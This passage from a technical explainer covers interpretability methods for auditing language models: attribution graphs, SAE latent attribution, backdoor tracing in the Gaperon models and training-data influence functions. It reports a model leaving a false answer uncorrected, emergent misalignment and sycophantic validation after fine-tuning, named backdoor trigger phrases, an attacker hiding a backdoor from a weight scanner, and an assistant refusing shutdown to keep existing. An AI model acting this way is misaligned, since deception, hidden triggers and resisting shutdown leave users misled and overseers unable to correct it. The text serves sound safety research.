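The graph explains where the number came from, but that doesn't fully clear the model of dishonesty. Latents for deception and mistakes became active after the model had written 491, and a separate model trained to describe activations in words also linked the answer to deception. Anthropic interprets this as the model recognising the discrepancy afterwards, but it did not correct the false report.

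The second case came from training. While solving a geometry problem, the model repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24 but kept writing 48. Training had mistakenly rewarded 48 for this problem. In the graph, the wrong answer traced back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the question, which supports the explanation that the model had memorised 48.

In both cases, Anthropic found the strange behaviour through automated conversations with the model and a review of training data, before it made a graph. The accounts of these cases describe no interventions on the traced features. The rewarded answer of 48 gives some independent support for the second explanation, while the first depends more on the graph being right.

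## OpenAI's search for the features behind misaligned answers

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. Dupré la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI wanted to explain behaviour that recurs across many answers, such as giving malicious advice. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), they used a form of gradient × input to rank about two million SAE latents by how much they contributed to bad answers. Their method is simpler than an attribution graph because it scores latents at a single layer and doesn't trace how they affect each other.

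### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset. If that dataset contains a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, the model may also give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

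An earlier OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the latents responsible by comparing the chat model GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the behaviour, and average each latent's activation.
2. Rank all 2.1 million latents by how much their average rose, and keep the top 1,000.
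3. Steer the original model with each of these, which means adding the latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. Another model grades the answers.
4. Take the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment and steer again, using the greatest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

Testing a latent by steering requires generating new answers, so testing all 2.1 million would take far too much computation. Latents ranked outside the top 1,000 are never tested, even if they strongly affect the answers.

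The final ten latents suggest that this is a real risk, because none of them was among the nine latents whose activation changed most. The latent with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call "toxic persona", ranked 10th by change in activation, and the others ranked 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open-weight models and found no correlation between a latent's rank and its steering effect. Most of the latents that changed a lot had no obvious connection to misalignment and concerned things like conversation structure.

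*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a harmless example of the same problem. Google's Gemma 2 assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The researchers ranked latents by a statistical measure of how their activations vary with the output. Removing the top latent hardly changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. A single backward pass predicted both results closely.

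### Estimating the effect of removing a latent

Dupré la Tour and Mossing define a latent's contribution by what would happen without it. Let C be a bad answer and L = −log P(C) its log-loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to give C. Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at token t of the prompt, and $d_i$ the unit vector in latent i's direction. The projection $a_t \cdot d_i$ measures how strongly the activations point in that direction.

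Mean ablation replaces this projection with its average over a large set of prompts, $\bar{a} \cdot d_i$. If $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after this replacement, the change is

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{ablated}} - L.$$

Measuring this exactly takes a separate forward pass for every latent, so Dupré la Tour and Mossing use the same first-order estimate as in attribution patching, with the average as the baseline instead of a second prompt. The slope of the loss along the latent's direction is $g_t \cdot d_i$, where $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to $a_t$, and the ablation moves the projection by $(\bar{a} - a_t) \cdot d_i$, so

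$$\Delta L \approx -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

The program averages the scores over all the prompt's tokens.

Consider two latents:

| Latent | Gradient | Activation above average | Predicted rise in loss if removed | Predicted fall in loss if raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Removing A should cut the answer's probability to about 45% of its original value, since $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45. Removing B should leave it at about 90%.

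The gradient alone would rank B first, and strengthening B would indeed make the bad answer more likely. But B was hardly more active than usual, so it contributed little to the answer the model gave. Dupré la Tour and Mossing therefore use gradients to find latents that could cause an answer, and attribution to estimate which ones did.

For the same reason, they recommend scoring only answers that the model wrote itself. The formula also produces scores for answers written by a person or another model, but those scores would not explain anything the model did. They would only indicate what made an unlikely text slightly more or less likely. The argument is sensible, but they did not test it.

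Because the baseline is an average, a latent can also contribute by being less active than usual. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a companion post, found that fine-tuning on bad advice weakens latents associated with clear, practical explanations. Suppose such a latent is 1.5 below average and has a gradient of 0.5. Its score is −0.5 × (−1.5) = 0.75, which is positive because restoring the latent to its average would make the bad answer less likely. An attribution graph would leave this latent out because it includes only active features.

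The estimate can be far too low under saturation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already applied the same kind of estimate to SAE latents in a small model and found it accurate except in the earliest layers, where it was too low. OpenAI used a middle layer, where the underestimate may be less severe.

The other weakness is that a projection can differ from the latent's activation. Two million directions share a space with far fewer dimensions, so many of them overlap. If one latent has an activation of 4 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with another latent's, the other latent has a projection of 2 even when it is inactive. The inactive latent can then receive credit for the active one's effect.

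### Subtracting the score of a good answer

Many latents make a bad answer more likely just because they help the model write grammatical English or stay on topic. To filter these out, Dupré la Tour and Mossing sample several answers to the same prompt, pair a bad answer C with a good answer C′, and subtract the good answer's scores from the bad answer's. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) had used gradients in a similar way to explain why a model predicts one word instead of another.

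A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are the same whichever answer follows. Only the gradients differ, and the difference between the scores is

$$-\big((g_t^{C} - g_t^{C'}) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

Suppose two latents are both 2 above average. The first has gradients of −0.4 for the bad answer and −0.35 for the good one, so its scores are 0.8 and 0.7, a difference of 0.1. The second has gradients of −0.3 and 0.2, so its scores are 0.6 and −0.4. Its difference is 1.0, so it ranks well above the first. Averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of any particular wording.

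The scores estimate what made the bad answer more likely relative to the good one. They can't explain why the model gave the bad answer one time and the good one another, because both answers start from identical activations and the difference came from random sampling of words. The scores also cover only the prompt, so they miss any latent that becomes active after the model has started writing.

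### Results for two kinds of bad answer

The first experiment used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. Dupré la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. The second experiment used a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. This experiment used 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate answers.

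In each experiment, OpenAI's researchers took the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences and tested them by steering. They suppressed each latent in the misaligned model to see if its behaviour improved, and strengthened it in a separate, aligned model to see if the bad behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the answers. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models.

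In both experiments, the attribution list contained more latents that could steer the behaviour in either direction, and the average effect was larger. Many of the top latents for broad misalignment also looked relevant. The words most closely aligned with their directions included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan".

This is good evidence that attribution ranks useful latents higher, which greatly reduces the steering needed to find them. It doesn't show that a longer search by activation would have missed them. The earlier study tested 1,000 latents, and six of its ten strongest ranked below 100th by activation, so a cut-off at 100 puts the activation search at a disadvantage. The attribution ranking also used extra information from examples of good and bad answers.

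The same latent ranked first by attribution in both experiments. Steering an aligned model with it also had the largest effect of any latent tested, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, but steering with it produces aggressive and often violent rhetoric. Dupré la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

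Someone who had read only the activating texts might have labelled it "politics". Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that such mismatches are common. Latents that respond to particular words are rarely the ones that make the model produce those words. For example, strengthening a latent that responds to "primary" made a model repeat "school".

The latent's first place in both attribution rankings is better evidence that the behaviours share a cause than the two steering results are, since the attribution scores come from answers that the models gave without steering. The steering results don't prove a shared cause, because pushing a model towards extreme rhetoric could make its answers worse on almost any test.

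### Why steering can't confirm the explanation

Steering changes a latent by a chosen amount, regardless of how active it originally was. If we subtract 2 from each latent in the table above, the predicted rise in loss is 0.8 for A and 2.0 for B. This makes B look more important, although A contributed eight times as much to the original answer. So even suppressing a latent mainly tests whether it *can* change the behaviour, which is what the gradient alone predicts.

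Dupré la Tour and Mossing did not compare their ranking with one based on gradients alone, and they do not report running actual mean ablations to check the estimates. Their experiments therefore leave the distinction between "could" and "did" largely untested.

Guo and colleagues come closer to testing it. They removed single latents in four language models. When this changed the output, the gradient estimate predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear model fitted to the activations. But their tasks had short, known answers, such as capital cities, and changes to a long malicious answer may be harder to predict.

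Strong steering can also produce a behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered one model to put verbs in the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were, respectively, 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in activations when the models did these tasks naturally. At the natural size, they had almost no effect. These vectors came from attention heads, but the same could happen with SAE latents. When Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 3 with a single latent, 62% of its answers became misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

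A latent's effect also depends on the direction of steering. In the companion post, strengthening one weakened latent brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But many of the latents that were best at restoring alignment caused little misalignment when OpenAI suppressed them in the original model. In two of Vetter and colleagues' models, suppressing the latents that were best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it.

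To explain a particular answer, an auditor can instead check the top 100 latents with real mean ablations on that prompt, much as Nanda recommends for attribution patching.

### What the auditor has to know already

The method needs bad answers, good answers to the same prompts, and a grader that tells them apart, so it can only start once someone has seen the behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even their earlier study was a fairly easy audit because the behaviour was known, common and simple to grade.

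Wang and colleagues also ranked the latents by comparing activations on examples from the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that revealed the misalignment. The toxic persona latent came 58th, and three latents for sarcasm came 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor reading through the top 100 might have become suspicious before seeing any malicious answers. The toxic persona latent also became more active when just 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. However, this comparison requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and two of the ten strongest latents ranked outside the top 1,000.

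Attribution can sometimes work without examples of bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender matched profession perfectly. They used attribution to find the latents behind its ordinary predictions, then removed those that a person judged irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. This worked because a person could recognise that gender was irrelevant, but it may be much harder to judge the relevance of a latent like the "provocative" one.

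An auditor might use a latent like that one to get from a known problem to an unknown one. An auditor who had noticed only the undesirable validation would have found the latent at the top of the list, and steering with it would have produced violent rhetoric that they weren't looking for. But steering produced misaligned answers in an aligned model too, so the auditor would still have to find prompts that bring out the rhetoric without steering.

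## A backdoored language model whose trigger is known

A language model, like an image classifier, can have a backdoor, which is behaviour planted during training that appears when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary questioning is very unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Researchers can study a backdoor more easily if they know its trigger and effect, because they can then check which SAE latents control the behaviour and whether attribution identifies them.

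### The Gaperon models

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French-English language models with about 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted two harmless backdoors. The models continue an English text in French after the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and in German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum".

The training data contained 25,600 examples of each phrase, and the models trained on each example only once among trillions of tokens. In tests on new text, the 8-billion-parameter model still switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3%.

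### From the trigger to French words

Two patching studies traced how this works. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) copied activations from prompts with a real trigger into prompts with a fake trigger of the same length. They found that the model combines the trigger's tokens into a usable signal within the first quarter of its layers. They also listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the same language. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model and language, whereas two random lists would rarely share any. The backdoor therefore seems to reuse parts of the model that already help to choose the output language.

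Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, numbered 0 to 31:

1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger at its last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
2. The residual stream carries the signal through the middle layers at that one position.
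3. The MLP in layer 31 turns the signal into higher logits for French words. Restoring this MLP's output alone recovered 62% of the trigger's effect on the logits.

Corrupting the last trigger token's activations at any one layer almost completely stopped the switch to French. But it could also make the model write nonsense, so it is a crude way to remove a backdoor.

Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell French from English using the activations at each layer. Between layers 17 and 26, these classifiers labelled the triggered prompts as English, even though the activations contained the signal for French. An auditor watching for signs of French would have seen nothing unusual until late in the forward pass.

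### Selecting latents with a three-way contrast

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, asked whether SAEs could split this path into smaller pieces with separate roles. Some latents might detect the trigger, others might carry its signal, and others might take part in the final readout, where the model turns the signal into words. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs, and compared latents on three kinds of text:

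- **Triggered prompts:** 5,000 English texts followed by a trigger.
- **Translation requests:** 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the target language.
- **Ordinary text:** 100,000 documents from the models' training mixture, without the triggers.

The translation requests help separate the trigger from its effect. A latent that is active for both triggered prompts and translation requests probably represents French, or translation in general.

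Each latent receives an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts) and recall R (the share of triggered prompts on which it is active):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A perfect detector scores 1. A latent scores 0.32 if it is active on 95% of triggered prompts but is active on other text so often that its precision is only 19%.

### Ablation and steering at layer 15

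A high F1 score shows only that a latent responds to the trigger, so Antoun and colleagues also intervened on up to ten of the highest-scoring latents from each SAE. For ablation, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and set all the selected latents to zero. They counted the result only if the model still produced the target language at least half the time with the reconstruction alone. For steering, they added one latent's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger. Each test used 100 prompts, and a language-identification program labelled the continuations.

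The table shows results from layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Each row describes one SAE and one trigger, and the two residual-stream rows come from the same SAE. The last three columns give the share of continuations in the target language.

| Trigger | Location of the SAE | Best F1 | Steered, no trigger | Triggered, before ablation | Triggered, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
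| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

All three SAEs contained an almost perfect detector, but only the residual-stream latents gave any control. For French, steering produced French 89% of the time (95% interval 81% to 94%), and ablation lowered the French rate by 79 percentage points (70 to 87). For German, ablation lowered the rate by 92 points (86 to 97), but steering never produced German (0% to 4%).

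These intervals account only for the choice of prompts, even though the researchers reported the best of several SAEs. Of the four residual-stream SAEs at this layer, two lost the French switch completely in reconstruction, so ablation could not be tested. With a third, which had four times as many latents as the one in the table, ablation lowered the French rate from 89% to 28%, but steering reached only 4%.

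The steering test may also underestimate the effect of latents that detect the trigger well. The steering strength is at most 4 times the latent's highest activation on prompts without the trigger. That activation should be close to zero for a latent that is active only on the trigger, so even the strongest setting might add almost nothing. The ablation results are therefore better evidence than the steering results that the attention and MLP latents don't control the backdoored behaviour.

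Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is hard to induce because it made up less than 1% of the training data. But another of their SAEs, trained on text without the triggers, contained a latent at the same layer that produced German 93% of the time. A single direction can evidently push the model into German, so the latents selected for the German trigger were the wrong ones.

The same latent in the residual-stream SAE was the best detector of both triggers. The contrast could not rule out a shared latent, because neither control group contained the other trigger. This latent probably indicates that one of the phrases is present, and something else must determine which language follows.

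### High attribution without control at layer 31

Attribution would be a cheaper way to search for the latents that matter. Antoun and colleagues started the backward pass from the logits at the last trigger token:

$$M = \sum_{v \in \text{French}} \ell_v - \sum_{v \in \text{English}} \ell_v .$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the logit of token v. The French set contained up to 20 tokens from the beginnings of French continuations, and the English set came from six common words, such as "the" and "is". The score of latent j is its activation times its gradient, $h_j\,\partial M/\partial h_j$, which is gradient × input with a baseline of zero.

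They calculated these scores on 50 triggered prompts for nearly every layer of the two smaller models. These models had 130 candidate latents with an F1 above 0.05, 50 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 80 in the larger one. Of these, 105 ranked among the 20 latents with the largest absolute scores on at least half of the prompts.

The test may have been easy to pass, so this apparently strong agreement may be weak evidence. Training targeted an average of one active latent per token, and an inactive latent scores zero. If fewer than 20 latents are active at the last trigger token, almost any active latent will make the top 20, and the candidates had already been selected for being active there.

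The choice of M is also questionable. With 20 French tokens and six English ones, a latent that raises every logit by 0.1 raises M by 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, although it doesn't change any probabilities. Comparing the average logits, as Kulumba and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

The clearest mismatch came from layer 31 of the 8-billion-parameter model, after the last MLP. Its three candidates ranked in the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts, but steering with any of them produced French at most 3% of the time. Ablating all three didn't stop the switch to French. The French rate rose from 71% to 77% on 100 prompts, a difference that may well be chance.

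The best detector of the three mostly promotes common French words, so Antoun and colleagues conclude that these latents reflect a choice of language the model has already made. Such a latent can contribute to the output without controlling it. Suppose that, on a triggered prompt, the best French word has a logit of 18 and the best English word 15, and the latent supplies 1 of the 18. Its attribution is correctly 1, but removing it only lowers the French logit to 17, so French still wins. On a prompt without the trigger, English might lead 18 to 12. Adding the latent at four times its usual strength raises the French logit to 16, which is still too low to change the language.

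Attribution estimated the effect on M at one token, while the interventions recorded the language of a continuation of up to 64 tokens, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the gradient estimates were wrong. To check the estimates, one would have to ablate each latent and measure the change in M.

The result complicates a pattern that Arad and colleagues found in Google's Gemma 2, where the latents most useful for steering were usually in the last third of the layers. In Gaperon, steering with these latents at the last layer was too late to change the language.

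### Backup paths and reconstruction error

Ablation can also fail because other parts of the model make up for the loss, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 Small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a similar effect between whole attention layers in a larger model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example of how to measure this. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3.

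Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair after an ablation doesn't require a backup that switches on. In their experiments, many later components already opposed the ablated component in the intact model. As ablation weakened that component's signal, they opposed it less, which looked like repair.

When Lasnier and colleagues ablated the heads used for both the triggers and ordinary language, the Gaperon models became worse at predicting German text, but the two larger models hardly became worse at predicting French. The researchers attribute the small effect on French to redundant paths that developed because the models saw so much French in training. Similar redundancy could explain why ablating attention or MLP latents at layer 15 had so little effect.

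Repair by later components is a poor explanation for layer 31, because no attention head or MLP follows it, only the final normalisation and the multiplication that produces the logits. Normalisation can compensate a little by scaling up what is left, but the French signal must still be present in the same activations.

A more likely explanation is that other latents at layer 31 also promote French and the selection rule excluded them. Suppose a latent is active on all 5,000 triggered prompts and on 250,000 tokens of ordinary French. Its precision is about 2% and its F1 about 0.04, just below the cut-off of 0.05, so it would not become a candidate however much it contributed to the French output. The contrast selects latents specific to the trigger, but by the last layer the model may use the same latents as it does for other French text. Ablating the latents with the highest attribution,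 regardless of F1, would test this.

Reconstruction error could account for part of the mismatch. Antoun and colleagues added the SAE's error back to its reconstruction for attribution, so the scores reflect the original model's computation, but they left the error out for ablation. The two methods therefore examined somewhat different computations. With the layer 31 reconstruction, the model produced French on only 71% of triggered prompts, compared with about 99% for the unaltered model in the developers' tests.

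But the error can't have kept the model writing French after the ablation, because it was no longer there. It also doesn't explain the failed steering, which added a direction to the model's original activations.

### What changes when the trigger is unknown

The researchers needed to know the backdoor at every step. They used the trigger to select latents and the response to define M and grade the continuations, so an auditor who knew neither could not have started the analysis.

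Antoun and colleagues came closest to a blind audit with SAEs trained on text without triggers, though they still used triggered prompts to select the latents. At layer 15, some of these SAEs contained latents that could steer the model into French or German. But simply replacing the activations with these SAEs' reconstructions lowered the French rate on triggered prompts to 16% and the German rate to 0%. The SAEs apparently failed to reproduce most of the trigger's signal. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 also leave structure in their errors that more latents could have captured. Results were better at layer 26, where ablation lowered the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%.

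An auditor might instead know the behaviour but not the trigger. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* studies this case with models that give a fixed reply whenever a prompt mentions a certain topic, such as fruit. One of its methods uses SAE attribution to find a direction that produces the reply, then compares that direction with labelled latents to guess the topic. The Gaperon results suggest that this method could miss the trigger, because the latents that score highly for a response may relate only to the response itself.

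Other researchers search for triggers without attribution. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes work towards a scanner for models with public weights. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts text that the model has memorised and ranks suspicious phrases, without prior knowledge of the backdoor. This depends on the trigger appearing in the extracted text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

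*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that searches a fine-tuned model's weights for signs of a trigger, without running the model. The method identified one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. It identified none for 16 backdoors when an attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers it scans and disguised those layers with noise, which didn't make the backdoor less effective.

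## Tracing an output to training data

A backdoor enters a model through its training data, and so do many unwanted behaviours that nobody planted. An auditor who has the data can look for the examples that led the model to give a particular answer by comparing the weight gradient that each example contributes in training with the weight gradient of the answer. If the two point in similar directions, training on the example made the answer more likely.

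### The effect of one training step

Let L(z) be the loss on a training example z, and L(z′) the loss on the answer to be explained. A training step on z moves the weights by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. To first order, the loss on z′ changes by its own gradient times this movement, so it falls by about

$$\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z').$$

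For example, a model might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with current weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for each weight is the error (prediction minus target) times that weight's input.

| | Inputs | Target | Prediction | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to be explained | 2, 1 | 4 | 2 | −4, −2 |
| Training example A | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 | −2, −4 |
| Training example B | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |

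The dot product for A is (−2)(−4) + (−4)(−2) = 16. With a step size of 0.01, training on A should lower the loss on the answer by 0.16, and it actually lowers it by 0.157, from 2 to 1.843. The dot product for B is −4, so training on B should raise the loss by 0.04, and the actual rise is almost exactly that. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for A would be 1.6, but the loss would fall by only 1.28.

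Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these estimates over every step that used the example. They call the method TracIn:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t\,:\,z\text{ used at step }t} \eta_t\,\nabla L_t(z)\cdot\nabla L_t(z').$$

If the scores used exact changes in loss, the scores of all the training examples would sum to the total fall in the loss on z′ during training. Integrated gradients have the same property along a path of inputs, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes TracIn as their counterpart for training examples. TracIn's first-order estimates can be accurate because each training step is small. For a digit classifier, the estimated and actual changes in loss per step had a correlation of 0.978.

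The practical version is less exact. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that nobody trains a large model on one example at a time. Developers also don't keep the weights from every step. Garima and colleagues therefore divide each batch's effect among its members and calculate the dot products only at a few saved checkpoints. A checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last one did, because the loss had flattened by the end and the gradients were small.

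One test of the method gave wrong labels to 10% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a set of small images, then ranked all the photographs by each one's influence on its own loss. A mislabelled photograph should rank highly, because little else in the data teaches the network to give it that label. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled photographs, compared with less than 50% for two older methods.

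### Estimating the effect of removal

One of those older methods, influence functions, asks what would have happened without the example. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to neural networks. (It also chose the influential training images in the user study of classifiers with planted shortcuts.) With n training examples, removing z should raise the loss on z′ by about

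$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The new term is H, the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. In directions of high curvature, removing one example changes the weights little, because even a small movement makes the predictions for other examples worse. Where the loss is flat, a single example can shift the weights a long way. Multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for this by shrinking components along high-curvature directions and enlarging those along flat ones.

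Suppose the table's gradients for A and the answer come from a fully trained network. Each weight contributes 8 to their plain dot product of 16. If the curvature is 8 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, and the weights don't interact, dividing by the curvature changes the contributions to 8/8 = 1 and 8/0.5 = 16. If A is one of 1,000 training examples, removing it should then raise the loss on the answer by 17/1,000, nearly all of it through the second weight.

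The number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of weights, which is too many to store for a large network. Koh and Liang use repeated gradient calculations to approximate $H^{-1}\nabla L(z')$ once for each answer. Scoring each training example then takes only its own gradient and a dot product with that vector.

In one case, a simple model predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The researchers had removed all but four of the children from its 20,000 training records, and three of those four had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children. The cause was not obvious from its weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when the researchers measured how much each training patient influenced the wrong prediction for one child, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential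 as any other patient.

### Why retraining can give a different answer

The formula calculates the effect of reducing an example's weight very slightly and extrapolates linearly to complete removal. Suppose a model has one parameter, which learns the average of 750 zeros and 250 fours and so equals 1. The formula predicts that removing one four will lower the parameter by 3/1,000 = 0.003, which matches the true change to three decimal places. For removing all 250 fours, it predicts a fall of 0.75, but the true fall is 1 because only zeros remain. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term to reduce this error for groups.

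This case also shows why having many similar training examples is a problem even when the estimate is accurate. Together the fours explain the whole result, but none has a noticeable influence alone. Garima and colleagues consider this a weakness of defining influence by removal, because deleting one of several near-copies may have no effect even when the copies jointly matter.

Influence functions also rely on the assumption that training has reached the lowest possible loss. Training usually stops earlier, so if you remove an example and continue training, the measured change in loss includes the effect of the extra training. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) trained an ImageNet classifier for two more passes on all 1.2 million images. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single training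 image.

Their main experiments compared influence scores with the results of removing examples and continuing training. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 weights but 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. These figures are for the test image with the highest loss, and the scores' accuracy varied considerably between test images. On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images, though noise in the retraining results makes them hard to interpret.

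Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the scores are mostly accurate estimates of something else. Their alternative starts from the trained weights θˢ and looks for new weights θ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

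The first term, where D measures the difference between two predictions, keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to the original ones. The middle term pushes the network to do worse on z, and the last keeps the weights close to their original values. The solution is a network that has partly unlearned z and otherwise changed as little as possible. Bae and colleagues call the resulting change the proximal Bregman response function.

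Researchers removed 20 random training images, one at a time, from the training data of several digit classifiers. The table shows the correlation between influence scores and the change in test loss under each procedure.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the trained weights | Partial unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
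| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations in the first two columns are imprecise because they rest on only 20 removals per network, but the contrast with the last column is hard to dismiss. Bae and colleagues think answering the unlearning question is good enough for finding mislabelled or influential examples. That seems right for an auditor who wants a list of examples to read, but it doesn't help one who wants to know whether deleting those examples and retraining would remove the behaviour.

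### Influence functions in large language models

Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions only to models with up to about 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) reached 52 billion by approximating the Hessian with EK-FAC. This method ignores interactions between layers, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian still has a trillion entries. EK-FAC builds this part from two matrices with a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC then rescales the result to match the size of real gradients in each direction.

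The researchers used only the weights of the MLP layers, which seems to lose some accuracy. For a model with about 1.6 million MLP and attention weights, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives an accuracy score of 0.612 with the attention weights and 0.523 without them.

Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential training texts were more abstractly related to the output in larger models. In one conversation, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and wrote that it would like to "continue existing". For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts, such as a passage about a government with no right to continue existing, shared short phrases with this answer. For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal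 asks its crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. For an answer about making paperclips at any cost, one of the smaller model's top texts was only the word "paper" repeated, while the largest model's top texts were mostly articles about the dangers of powerful AI.

Grosse and colleagues take this as evidence that the assistant was imitating characters and scenarios from its training data, but as only weak evidence against planning. This is because if the model had learned to plan from a great many texts, no single text would rank among the most influential. The evidence is also limited because the influence calculations used models that had only been pretrained, while Anthropic had fine-tuned the assistant that wrote the answers. The researchers could also search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

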